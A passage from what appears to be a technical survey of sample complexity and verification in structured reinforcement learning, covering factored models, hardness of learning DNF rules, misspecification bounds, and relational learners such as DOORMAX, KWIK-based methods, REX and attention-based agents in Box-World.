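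A factor of 160 is much less than the table above suggests, mainly because errors in the separate tables add up. Osband and Van Roy show that the error in the predicted next state is at most the sum of the errors in those tables. To keep that sum constant, each of 20 tables must be about 20 times as accurate, which takes about 400 times as much data. These figures also leave out constants. With their constants included, Osband and Van Roy's factored bound becomes informative only after about 8 billion steps. It is an upper bound, so the algorithms may do much better in practice.

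### Planning with a factored model

Once the agent has learned the tables, it must still compute a good policy from them. Osband and Van Roy point out that this may take exponentially long even when the task has a short description. The tables are small because each machine directly affects only its neighbours, but those neighbours affect others at the next step. If the machines stand in a line, a failure at one end can reach the other end 19 steps later. The long-run value of a state can therefore depend on all 20 variables, and a table of those values has more than a million entries for 20 machines and would have about 10³⁰ for 100.

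Kearns and Koller's algorithm, often called Factored E³ (for "explicit explore or exploit"), clearly separates learning from planning. It resembles R-MAX but marks table entries as known instead of whole states. For planning, it adds a "wandering" value to each variable. A variable takes this value as soon as its next value depends on an unknown entry, and then keeps it. The agent computes two plans, one that assigns no reward to wandering and one that aims to reach it. Kearns and Koller proved that at least one of these plans is useful, because either the agent can earn close to the best possible reward using known entries, or some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown entry within H steps.

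Their theorem bounds both the number of actions and the computation time by a polynomial in the number of table entries. However, it assumes that the agent has a procedure for approximate planning, and it counts each call to that procedure as a single step of computation. They adopt this convention because exact planning methods take time that grows with the number of states, which makes them impractical here. The theorem therefore establishes that the agent needs little experience compared with the number of states, but leaves open how long it must compute. (The proof also requires far more than 100 observations per entry. For the 20 machines, with a tolerance of 0.1 and H = 10, the number is on the order of 10¹⁸.)

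Further assumptions can make the planning tractable. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for such tasks that assumes neither a planner nor a linear model of the transitions. It requires the value function to be a weighted sum of terms that each involve only a few related variables. If the value of the machine network depends on all the machines jointly, this assumption is false, and the algorithm has replaced a computational problem with approximation error.

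A planner must also use the structure. Pinon (2025), in *Computational limitations in Artificial Intelligence algorithms*, constructs tasks that defeat reinforcement learning methods that treat the model as a black box, which can query it for the result of an action but can't examine how it works. A verifier has a similar problem because it must account for every reachable state to prove that a policy never leads the machines into a forbidden combination. In the worst case, the 160 entries make this no easier than a full list of a million states would.

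### A short rule that is hard to find

For some classes of rules, finding a rule that fits the data is computationally hard. Suppose a controller has 100 yes-or-no sensors and must learn when to shut a plant down. A designer who wants a readable rule might ask for one of the form "(A and not B) or (C and D) or (E and F and not G)". This is a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form), which is true when all the conditions in at least one of its three terms hold.

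Each sensor can appear in a list as it is, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3³⁰⁰ such rules for 100 sensors. If some rule in a class C is perfect, then

(ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε. The logarithm of 3³⁰⁰ is about 330. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 3,300 examples are enough. The difficulty is finding a rule that fits them, since there are about 10¹⁴³ candidates.

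Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every distribution of examples unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a small chance of missing a "yes", and most computer scientists believe that it does not contain all of NP. The proof turns a graph into a set of examples that a 3-term DNF can fit only if the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring points match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a well-known hard problem. Learning is also hard for formulas with only two lists of conditions, for checklists of the form "at least k of these conditions hold", and for formulas that use each variable at most once.

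The hardness depends on requiring the answer to be a 3-term DNF. Researchers call learning under such a requirement proper learning. In improper learning, the learner may return a rule from a larger class. Any 3-term DNF can be rewritten as a 3-CNF, a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of at most three conditions. To convert it, one takes a condition from each of the DNF's three terms, joins them with "or", and repeats this for every possible choice. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* explains that a proof that one form is hard to learn does not rule out another form being easy.

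Learning a 3-CNF takes one pass through the data. For 100 sensors there are 1,313,600 possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that is false in an example where the plant should shut down. The remaining clauses form the strictest rule that still covers all those examples. But the class now contains 2^(1,313,600) rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 910,000, so the same formula gives 9.1 million examples instead of 3,300. Checking every clause against every example would take about 12 trillion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do.

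The short form therefore needs far fewer samples but may require an infeasible search, while the long form needs more samples but little computation. The choice of form also affects verification. To prove that a 3-term DNF never triggers a shutdown while the coolant pump is off, for example, one checks that each of the three lists contains a condition that is false when the pump is off. For a 3-CNF, the same question is a case of 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, so the form that takes less computation to learn can be hard to verify.

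A designer generally can't learn the long form and shorten it afterwards, either. A fast method that always found a 3-term DNF close to the learned rule, whenever one existed, would be a fast proper learner, which Pitt and Valiant's theorem rules out unless RP = NP. All these results concern the worst case, so a modern solver might still find a short rule quickly on a particular set of 3,300 examples.

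### When a less restricted learner needs fewer samples

Pinon's thesis gives a case in which a more expressive class needs less data, even though such a class usually contains more candidates and so might be expected to need more. The thesis compares learners that choose the shortest description that fits the data, where descriptions are either computer programs that run in polynomial time or Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. The programs stand in for architectures closer to a general-purpose computer, and the circuits stand in for simple neural networks that stack layers of the same kind.

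A program, for example, can test whether a string of bits reads the same backwards with one loop, and the length of its code barely depends on the length of the string. A circuit needs a separate comparison for each mirrored pair of bits, so a string of 1,000 bits requires 500 comparisons. The number of samples needed to learn the rule depends on how many descriptions are at least as short as the right one, and that number is larger for the circuit because its description is longer.

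Pinon proves that the saving from using programs can grow at least in proportion to input size. Whether it can grow faster is linked to open problems in computational complexity, but an assumption from research on derandomisation (making algorithms work without random choices) implies a clear advantage for expressive architectures. Restricting a learner to simple circuits to make proofs easier might therefore increase the number of samples it needs, even if the circuits can represent the right rule exactly.

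The comparison covers only samples, not the computation needed to find the shortest program, which may be enormous. Expressive programs are also harder to verify, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a given specification on all inputs. Pinon's result still undermines a common argument for built-in structure, that a narrower language always makes learning easier. A restriction saves samples only if it removes wrong candidates without making the right one much longer.

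### When the structure is slightly wrong

A false assumption about the structure of a task can cause an error that more data will not remove. The product formula for the 20 machines assumes that, given the current state, each machine breaks independently of the others. If each machine has a 1% chance of breaking in a step, the model gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ that all 20 break at once. If a power cut breaks all 20 once in a thousand steps, that probability is too low by a factor of 10³⁷, even though the table for each machine may be perfectly accurate. A proof based on the model would contain the same error.

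Leaving out a parent causes a similar problem. If a machine's chance of breaking is 10% when a fan is on and 50% when it is off, and the fan is on half the time, a table that omits the fan converges to 30%. Adding the fan as a fourth parent to every table would double the number of entries from 160 to 320 and the minimum number of transitions from 800 to 1,600. When a designer is unsure about one dependency, including it is usually worth the extra data.

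Many structured learners approximate the value function instead of the transitions. A theorem by Singh and Yee, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduces, limits the loss from errors in such an approximation. If the estimated value of every state is within η of its true optimal value, an agent that acts greedily on the estimates loses at most 2γη/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this limit is 198η, which is a large multiple of η but does not grow with the number of states.

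The theorem assumes that the agent already has the good approximation. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that finding it can take an exponential number of samples. Their example is a binary tree with H levels, in which the agent goes left or right at each level and exactly one of the final states pays a reward. The agent receives d features of each state, and some weighted sum of them predicts the value of every action under every policy to within η. Even so, an algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 needs at least on the order of

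min{S, 2^H, exp(dη²/16)}

episodes. With 20 levels, η = 0.1 and about 22,000 features, this is roughly a million, so the features save almost nothing. The result holds even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads and lacks only the reward.

Du and colleagues build the features from random vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. The right weights are then the rewarding state's own vector, which gives a prediction of about one for that state and about zero for all the others. They argue that the example is typical, because almost any random choice of features works. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, draw a different conclusion from this, that the features contain no information about where the reward is, since someone who knew nothing about the rewards could have produced them. They show that learning is efficient when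 η√d is small, because a few features can't achieve a small error unless they contain information about the task.

Lattimore and colleagues quantify the trade-off for bandit problems, in which the agent makes a single choice and receives a reward. Suppose 100 features predict the reward of every action to within 0.001. For some sets of features, finding an action within about 0.001 of the best takes at least 118,000 trials on average. If the learner accepts an action within 0.03 of the best, about 630 trials are enough, however many actions there are. The learner tries a selected set of actions, fits weights to the features and uses them to predict the rewards of the rest. Small prediction errors at the tested actions can grow when the learner extrapolates, but selecting the actions well limits the amplification to about √d, where d is the number of features. If the features were accurate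 only to within 0.05, the guaranteed error would be about 1.5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

Ordinary prediction avoids this amplification because the learner needs to be right only on average. An agent that searches for the best action is drawn to actions its model overrates, so it needs predictions that are accurate everywhere. More data does not help beyond a certain point. In the bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove for noisy rewards, the regret from limited data grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the regret from misspecification grows in proportion to the number itself. Ignoring logarithms, misspecification dominates after about 1/η² rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for η = 0.01. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) finds the same proportional growth for a class of Markov decision processes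 and notes that it is unavoidable in general.

Some structures are less sensitive to misspecification. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies learners that use a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. When such a learner works from data collected in advance, certain one-dimensional kernels amplify misspecification only logarithmically, and products of these kernels amplify it only slightly more. This is because an error in one region has little effect on predictions elsewhere. A designer who expects some misspecification may therefore prefer structure that keeps errors local.

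Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound for learning policies that does not depend on misspecification. In their example, a simple linear rule represents the best policy exactly, and a clear margin separates the best action from the other one. The learner still needs at least on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes, which is about a million for H = 20 steps and d = 20 features, because a run that misses the reward gives it almost no information about where the reward is. If an expert demonstrates the task, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Restricting an agent to simple policies therefore does not guarantee that it can find a good one by trial and error.

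### Less data for a guarantee

Structure can also reduce the amount of data needed to guarantee a property of the finished policy. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) studies safe policy improvement, in which the learner has only a log of a system's decisions under an existing policy and must produce a new policy that, with high probability, performs no worse. This guarantee matters to operators who will not risk replacing a working controller with a worse one.

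Simão builds on a method that looks for improvements only among actions with enough data. If the log contains too few examples of an action in a state, the new policy chooses that action there as often as the old one did. This makes the learner very cautious in a large task. Suppose the log for the 20 machines contains 10,000 transitions under one action. That is about one for every hundred states, so the learner would copy the old policy almost everywhere.

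With a factored model, the learner counts observations of table entries instead. The same 10,000 transitions give each of the eight entries in a machine's table an average of 1,250 observations. The learner can then estimate an action's effect in a state that never appears in the log, because it has seen each machine's local situation in other states. Simão reports that the factored algorithms need "orders of magnitude fewer data" to find better policies than versions that ignore the structure, and that they can improve on the old policy even when the log covers only part of the task. One version learns the parents of each variable from the log, so the designer does not have to supply them.

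"Safe" here means only that the new policy is unlikely to perform worse on average than the old one, so a ring robot that used to walk through meetings could keep doing so.

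## Learning rules about objects: sample savings and the price of a guarantee

The factored learner for the 20 machines keeps a separate table for each machine, even if all the machines are the same model. A relational representation removes this duplication. It describes a state by objects and the relations between them, so a learner can store one rule for "a machine and its two neighbours" and apply it to every machine. One table of eight entries covers the whole network, and each transition adds 20 observations to it. At 100 observations per entry, the minimum falls from 800 transitions to 40. With 100 machines the minimum is eight, so the learner needs less experience as the network grows.

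The saving depends on the machines being alike. If one of them is old and breaks twice as often as the rest, the shared table cannot be accurate for all of them.

Rules about objects are also well suited to proof, because a proof about one rule can cover any number of objects. Relational reinforcement learning studies learners that use such rules, so it is a good field in which to see whether a learner can have both the sample savings and a guarantee.

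### The blocks world

*Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski et al., 2001) tested the idea in the blocks world, a toy problem in which an agent moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. The agent did not know what its actions would do and had to learn a policy. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million, so keeping a separate entry for each arrangement soon becomes impractical. Dzeroski et al. instead used a tree that sorts situations by yes-or-no questions and stores an estimated value at the end of each branch. The questions can concern roles ("Is anything on top of the block to be moved?") instead of named blocks ("Is block 7 on block 3?"). This let the agent abstract from the particular goal and reuse what it had learned in more complex situations.

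The reuse had limits. Fern, Yoon and Givan, in *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, report that researchers had tried several relational representations of values, including trees, comparison with stored examples, and measures of similarity between graphs, but that none generalised well to different numbers of objects.

A small example shows why. Suppose the goal is to clear block A, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.9. With one, two or three blocks above A, the best possible values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A learner trained on four blocks encounters only these cases. With nine blocks above A, the value is 0.43, so the 0.81 that a tree stores for "three or more" is far too high. But the best policy is always to take the top block off A's stack and put it on the table.

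This policy is also easy to verify. Each move removes one block from above A, so if k blocks are above it and every move succeeds, A is clear after k moves. This argument holds for any number of blocks, whereas checking arrangements one at a time would mean examining 59 million for ten blocks alone.

Fern and colleagues therefore learned policies directly. Their method starts with a policy and a simulator. In each state it visits, it tries every action in the simulator, follows the current policy for a while after each one and averages the rewards. It then searches a language of relational rules for a policy that imitates the better choices, and repeats the process with that policy. Because a random policy almost never reaches a difficult goal, the method first practises on goals that a few random moves can reach, then gradually increases the number of moves. On benchmarks from planning competitions,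 the learned policies often performed well, and on the deterministic ones they compared favourably with FF, a leading planner of the time.

The simulator gives the learner a lot of knowledge in advance. With ten blocks on the table, there are 90 ways to put one block on another. Running ten trials of 20 steps for each would take 18,000 simulated steps to choose a single action. On a physical robot, each of those steps would be a real sample.

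Fern and colleagues' theoretical analysis gives the number and length of simulated runs needed to improve a policy with high probability, but only for an idealised version of their algorithm. The version they ran uses a greedy search through the rule language. They state that no automated technique could guarantee an optimal policy in these domains in reasonable time.

Later work made the learning faster and the policies shorter. *Policy Search Based Relational Reinforcement Learning using the Cross-Entropy Method* (Sarjant, 2013) describes Cerrla, an algorithm that gives each candidate rule a probability of being in the policy. It samples policies, runs them and raises the probabilities of rules that appear in the best ones. In the blocks world, Cerrla learned behaviour at least as good as that of earlier relational learners in less time. The compact rules make verification easier, but the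 search is heuristic. Researchers turned to learners that keep track of which predictions they can rely on in order to guarantee in advance how much experience is enough.

### KWIK learning

Li, Littman and Walsh defined such learners in 2008 under the name KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner receives an input, such as a state and an action, and must output either an accurate prediction or ⊥, which means "unknown". After each ⊥ it observes the right answer. The KWIK bound is the largest number of times it can output ⊥ in total. Accuracy is guaranteed only if the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner considers.

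The KWIK requirement is stricter than the PAC guarantee for a prediction rule. A PAC learner may be wrong on 1% of inputs without anyone knowing which ones, whereas a KWIK learner has to mark the doubtful inputs with ⊥. An agent can use these marks to explore, as in R-MAX, by treating every ⊥ as if it led to the maximum reward. A verifier would instead treat every ⊥ as a step that might lead anywhere. If the specification still holds, the proof depends only on the predictions the learner did make.

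### How DOORMAX learns from a wall

In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) applied KWIK learning to tasks made of objects. In an object-oriented Markov decision process, each object belongs to a class, such as Taxi or Wall, and has attributes, such as its position. The result of an interaction between two objects depends on their classes and the relation between them. Their learning algorithm is DOORMAX (Deterministic Object-Oriented R-MAX).

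The main example is the Taxi task. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid must pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop the passenger at another. It can move in four directions, pick up and drop off. The taxi can be in any of 25 cells, the passenger can be at any of the four places or in the taxi, and there are four possible destinations, which gives 500 states.

DOORMAX describes each state by seven yes-or-no facts, called terms. Four record whether a wall touches the taxi to the north, south, east or west. The other three record whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, whether it is at the destination and whether the passenger is inside. If the taxi is carrying the passenger and touches walls to the north and west, its condition is `1001001`. When it drives east from x = 2 to x = 3, it no longer touches the west wall, so the condition becomes `1000001`. It then drives east again, to x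 = 4.

| | Wall N | Wall S | Wall E | Wall W | At passenger | At destination | Passenger inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move east | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second move east | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Merged condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | \* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both moves had the same effect, "add 1 to x", so DOORMAX merges their two conditions. It keeps the digits that match and replaces any that differ with an asterisk, which matches either value. The result, `100*001`, means that a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east. A third move east from open ground with an empty taxi (`0000000`) would reduce the condition to `*00*00*`. After enough varied moves, the rule becomes `**0****`, which means that driving east adds 1 to x unless there is a wall to the east.

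DOORMAX must also learn what kind of effect an action has. The first move could have meant "add 1 to x" or "set x to 3", and the second "add 1 to x" or "set x to 4". If the designer has specified that driving east has at most one effect on x, DOORMAX discards the "set x" explanation, because it would now require two effects.

The condition does not include a wall's position, so once the taxi has failed to drive through one wall, DOORMAX predicts the same failure at every other wall where the seven terms have the same values. A learner with a separate entry for each location would have to drive into every one of those walls to learn the same thing.

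Merging cannot produce a false prediction as long as each effect has a single condition. The merged string keeps every digit on which the observations agree, so it includes every digit that the true condition requires and may include others. DOORMAX may therefore output ⊥ in a state where the action would have worked, but any effect it predicts will occur.

### The bound and the failures it omits

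For one action, one attribute and one type of effect, Diuk and colleagues prove that DOORMAX outputs ⊥ at most on the order of

nk + k + 1

times, where n is the number of terms and k is the largest number of different effects. Each part of the sum counts one way in which the learner can be surprised. It can see a new effect, which happens at most k times. It can see one effect too many, which happens once and rules out that type of effect. Or it can see a known effect under a condition that its rule does not match. In that case at least one digit turns into an asterisk for good, and since each of the k rules has n digits, this happens at most nk times.

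For seven terms and one effect, the sum is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. If the learner has to consider both "add" and "set" effects, the bound becomes 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. Neither number depends on grid size, so the bound is the same for a city of 25 cells as for one of a million, provided the same seven terms are enough.

However, the theorem counts only the samples in which an effect occurs, and there may be very many actions that change nothing. DOORMAX stores the condition of each failed action without merging it with others, so it learns nothing from a failure about conditions that differ by even one digit. This does little harm in Taxi, because seven terms allow at most 128 conditions.

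If a machine instead has 20 switches and starts only when two particular switches are on, the bound for 20 terms and one effect is 22. But the switches have 1,048,576 settings, three quarters of which fail, so an unlucky learner could meet 786,432 different failures before its first success. A learner that chose settings at random would need only four attempts on average. The worst case arises when the learner has little control over its conditions, or when the action needs many switches to be right at once.

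The short bound leaves out failures, which can take the longest to learn, but another algorithm has a bound that includes them. Diuk and colleagues explain that a variant of SLF-Rmax, an earlier method for learning which variables matter, needs at most on the order of nᴹ samples, where M is the largest number of terms in any condition. This bound is practical only when conditions are short. For the 20 switches, it is 400 samples if two switches matter and 8,000 if three do. If five matter, it is 3.2 million, which is more than the number of settings, so the guarantee is useless. Diuk and colleagues expected DOORMAX to be much faster in many domains, and conjectured that running the two algorithms in parallel would combine their advantages.

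### Results in Taxi and Pitfall

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored R-MAX, which explores in the same way but uses a factored representation. They repeated each experiment 100 times and counted the steps until the agent had an optimal policy for six test situations. They also used a larger version of the task, with 10 × 10 cells and eight passenger locations.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
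|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 |
| Factored R-MAX: steps | 1,676 | 19,866 |
| DOORMAX: steps | 529 | 821 |
| Factored R-MAX: time per step | 44 ms | 307 ms |
| DOORMAX: time per step | 14 ms | 294 ms |

DOORMAX needed about a third as many steps as Factored R-MAX on the small grid and about a twenty-fourth as many on the large grid. Factored R-MAX has to learn the effect of driving north separately for each value of y. Walls make the effect of driving east or west depend on both coordinates, so on the large grid it has to learn those effects for 100 cells.

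When the number of states grew by a factor of 14, DOORMAX needed only 1.55 times as many steps, but each step took 21 times as long. Multiplying steps by time per step gives a 33-fold increase in total computation, from about 7 seconds on the small grid to 4 minutes on the large one. This is probably because the agent still has to plan over individual states, and a short list of rules does not reduce their number. Its rival took about 1 hour and 42 minutes on the large grid. DOORMAX used far less computation in total because it needed fewer steps.

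It is harder to judge how much of the saving comes from supplied knowledge. Diuk and colleagues took some care with the comparison, giving Factored R-MAX the dependencies between variables and two helpful features. But they gave DOORMAX the relation "touches a wall to the north", which already encodes the knowledge that adjacent walls matter and distant ones do not. A factored learner that had the same four wall sensors and could predict changes in position would probably close much of the gap.

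A second test used the first screen of Pitfall, a 1982 video game in which a man runs and jumps past obstacles. A program identified objects by their colours and passed their positions to DOORMAX, which chose among seven actions. After 494 actions, DOORMAX had learned to cross the screen in 94, the fewest possible. The test included no rival algorithm, so it shows that the method works on a real game but not how many samples it saves.

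The rules that DOORMAX learned are short enough to read. One is that when the man faces right and jumps right, he moves 214 units. This rule doesn't account for a wall partway through the jump. It was good enough for the first screen, but a proof that relied on it could fail on another screen where something was in the way.

### When the assumptions fail

DOORMAX's guarantee requires each effect to have only one condition. Suppose a door opens if the agent has a key or knows a code. If the first term is "has key" and the second is "knows code", the agent might see the door open under `10` and later under `01`. DOORMAX merges these into `**`, which also matches `00`. If the agent has never tried the door without a key or code, DOORMAX will predict that it opens and mark the prediction as known. The verifier in the earlier example would accept the prediction and produce a false proof. SLF-Rmax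 learns more slowly, but its guarantee covers more tasks because it does not need this assumption.

The algorithm also assumes that actions are deterministic. Suppose the taxi tries to drive east on open ground, but its wheels slip once and it fails to move. DOORMAX records that driving east fails under the current condition. It checks its list of failures before its rules, and no later success removes the entry, so it would always predict that the taxi cannot drive east under that condition.

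Diuk and colleagues acknowledged that they had no provably efficient algorithm for stochastic tasks. Carlos Diuk's later dissertation, *An object-oriented representation for efficient reinforcement learning* (Diuk Wasser), presents learning algorithms with polynomial bounds for both deterministic and stochastic environments, and reports learning that is several orders of magnitude faster on a large class of problems. Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012), in *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that even the stochastic version may not suit a robot whose actions can go wrong in many rare ways. They add that the representation still lacked efficient planning algorithms.

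The designer chooses the relations, and that choice can determine whether a good rule exists. The policy for clearing block A has to find the top block of A's stack. With a relation "above", the rule checks that a block is above A and has nothing on it. With only the relation "on", the rule has to list the intermediate blocks, and any rule of fixed length fails on a tall enough stack. The proof that covers every number of blocks would then have no policy to apply to.

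The way rules refer to objects also affects the number of terms. For ten blocks, a list of facts of the form "block 3 is on block 7" has 90 entries, and DOORMAX's bound for one effect would be 92. A deictic representation refers to objects by their role in the situation, such as "the block in my hand" or "the block under the one I am reaching for". Five such terms would give a bound of 7, however many blocks there are. *Learning action representations using kernel perceptrons* (Mourão, 2011) uses deictic representations to learn what actions do when observations are noisy and incomplete, whereas DOORMAX assumes they are neither. Kernel perceptrons are classifiers that learn by comparing new cases with earlier ones, so the method relaxes DOORMAX's assumptions by changing both the learner and the vocabulary.

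### Walsh's bounds

Thomas Walsh, one of the inventors of KWIK, tried to extend its guarantees to general relational rules with random outcomes. These rules, called action schemas, describe what an action does to any suitable object. For example, a schema for picking up a block X might require that X has nothing on it and that the hand is empty. The hand then holds X with probability 0.9, and nothing changes with probability 0.1. A learner has to find the conditions, the possible effects and their probabilities.

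Walsh proved that, for certain classes of schemas, the experience needed for learning grows only polynomially with the size of the schemas and the number of objects. In the same tasks, the experience R-MAX needs grows exponentially with the number of objects, because the number of states does. If a teacher can demonstrate the task, the class of efficiently learnable schemas becomes strictly larger.

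Learning the probabilities is relatively easy when the learner can tell which effect occurred, but often it can't. If a robot tries to paint a block that is already red, success and failure look the same. The learner then has to consider several explanations for one observation while still unsure which effects are possible and what conditions they need. Walsh's solution nests KWIK learners, one for each part of the schema.

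Keeping the KWIK promise requires more computation. One general way to keep it is to store every rule that fits the data and output a prediction only when all of them agree. Suppose a condition involves three of 50 possible terms, each of which must be either true or false. There are 156,800 such conditions. With five terms instead of three, there are about 68 million. These counts don't include the possible effects and probabilities, which the learner must also consider. A learner without the promise can pick a single rule that fits well and act on it.

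Lang and colleagues report that Walsh evaluated some of these algorithms in settings with two or three objects. The methods for learning effects and for learning complete schemas had never been demonstrated in practice. Walsh described a complete KWIK learner of this kind as "clearly approaching the edge of tractability", and suggested that the difficulty might be inherent in KWIK and probably in online learning. The bounds also assume a restricted rule language, which excludes the rules that Lang and colleagues considered necessary for realistic domains.

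These algorithms look excellent when judged by sample complexity alone. The polynomial bound implies that a modest amount of experience would be enough, but nobody had managed to build such a learner.

### REX

Lang and colleagues wanted a system that worked with noisy actions and many objects. Their framework, REX (for "relational explorer"), adapts R-MAX and E³ to relational tasks. It combines a learner that extracts rules from experience, a planner that uses those rules, and a strategy for deciding when to explore.

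REX replaces R-MAX's visit counts with relational counts. R-MAX counts how often the agent has been in each exact state. Ten blocks have 59 million arrangements, so nearly every state is new and the agent would explore almost forever. A relational count also increases when the agent visits a similar state. If a robot has picked up 50 cubes from a table, its count for "pick up a clear cube from a table" is 50, even when the cubes are in an arrangement it has never seen. Lang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has opened one or two bathroom taps. It should then give less priority to trying the other taps, including the one in the kitchen.

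The features used for the counts determine what is treated as similar. One version of REX takes these features from the conditions of its learned rules. This is convenient, but a mistake in the rules can then affect exploration too. If the rules don't distinguish glass cubes from wooden ones, a robot with experience of 50 wooden cubes will treat glass ones as familiar and have no reason to investigate the difference.

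Lang and colleagues prove that REX explores efficiently if its learner meets the KWIK requirement and its planner is nearly optimal. The version they built meets neither condition. They chose a rule learner that is fast in practice but has no KWIK guarantee, partly because it can represent the noisy effects that Walsh's language excludes. The time needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of objects, so they used PRADA, a planner that samples sequences of actions and estimates the return of each.

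Lang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated robot arm that manipulates objects in three dimensions with realistic physics, and on domains from the international planning competition. In both settings it explored more effectively than existing methods that ignore relations, including factored ones, and it solved tasks in complex worlds where those methods failed. They call it the first practical and efficient solution for relational tasks in which the agent starts out knowing nothing about the effects of its actions.

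| Learner | Rules it can learn | Guarantee on experience | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOORMAX | Deterministic, one condition per effect | Yes, but failed actions are not counted | Taxi and Pitfall |
| Walsh's learners | With chance, in a restricted language | Yes, polynomial | Parts only, with two or three objects |
| REX with ideal parts | Whatever an ideal KWIK learner could handle | Yes | None |
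| REX as built | With chance and noise, in a richer language | None | Simulated robot arm and planning competition |

The sample savings came from the relational representation, and REX achieved them without a working guarantee. Keeping the guarantee required either a narrower rule language, as in DOORMAX, or barely feasible computation, as in Walsh's complete learner. The difficulty of building a guaranteed learner for rich relational tasks meant there was none to run against REX, so we cannot tell from these experiments how many extra samples a guarantee requires in such tasks.

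These are all guarantees about how quickly an agent learns. A developer who only wants to verify the finished policy could let a heuristic learner such as REX find the rules, stop the learning, and then prove that, if the rules are correct, the policy meets its specification. The rules themselves still have to be tested, and the relational representation can save samples there too. If a robot picks up a cube 300 times without a failure, and the attempts are independent, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Testing 20 different cubes separately would take 6,000 attempts, but if the cubes are alike, 300 attempts spread over all of them are enough.

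## Relational structure in neural and language-model agents

DOORMAX and REX both start with a list of objects and relations. An agent that sees only pixels has no such list, so researchers have looked for other ways to give it relational structure. Some build a bias towards relations into a neural network, some train weighted logical rules, and others have a language model write a program that describes the task. Rules and programs are much better suited to formal proof than networks are, but very few researchers have proved anything about them.

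### Attention between objects

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) puts the relational structure inside the network. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, first turns the screen into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. The agent adds each cell's position to its list and treats every cell as an object, even an empty one.

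An attention module then compares every cell with every other. For each cell i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are lists of numbers. The more closely the query of cell i matches the key of cell j, the more of cell j's value goes into the output for cell i:

output for cell i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the keys, and the weights for each cell add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The module uses the same function for every pair of cells, however far apart they are, much as a relational rule covers every pair of objects. Applying the module several times lets the network combine relations. Current language models rely on the same mechanism.

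To test the module, Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World, a room of 12 × 12 pixels with coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the goal, a gem. Opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to work out which boxes lead to the gem. In training, the path to the gem was one to four boxes long. The comparison agent had extra convolutional layers instead of attention. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent solved.

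| Levels | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| Path of 6 boxes | Over 88% | 5% |
| Path of 8 or 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

The second test used seven short tasks from the video game StarCraft II, with 10 billion training steps. The agent with attention beat a human grandmaster on four of them, but attention accounted for little of this success, since the agent without it won on two and usually scored nearly as well. Attention raised the score by 22% on one task and by at most 5% on the others. On a task of collecting minerals and gas, the agent without attention was 3% ahead, although Zambaldi and colleagues write that the relational agent did at least as well on every task. When they tested whether agents trained to control two soldiers could control five, the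 results varied widely between runs, and the advantage of attention shrank in larger networks. The relational bias therefore gave only a slight advantage in a game that other people had designed, compared with a large one in a task designed around relations.

Zambaldi and colleagues examined the trained network's attention weights and found that, in one part of the module, each key tended to give most of its weight to the locks it could open. But the weights are never exactly zero, so every cell has some influence on every output, and later layers can use that influence in any way. A verifier would therefore have to treat the agent like any other large network. The agent also failed on 3% of the levels with new pairs of keys and locks, so the claim that it can use any key correctly is false.

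### Policies made of weighted rules

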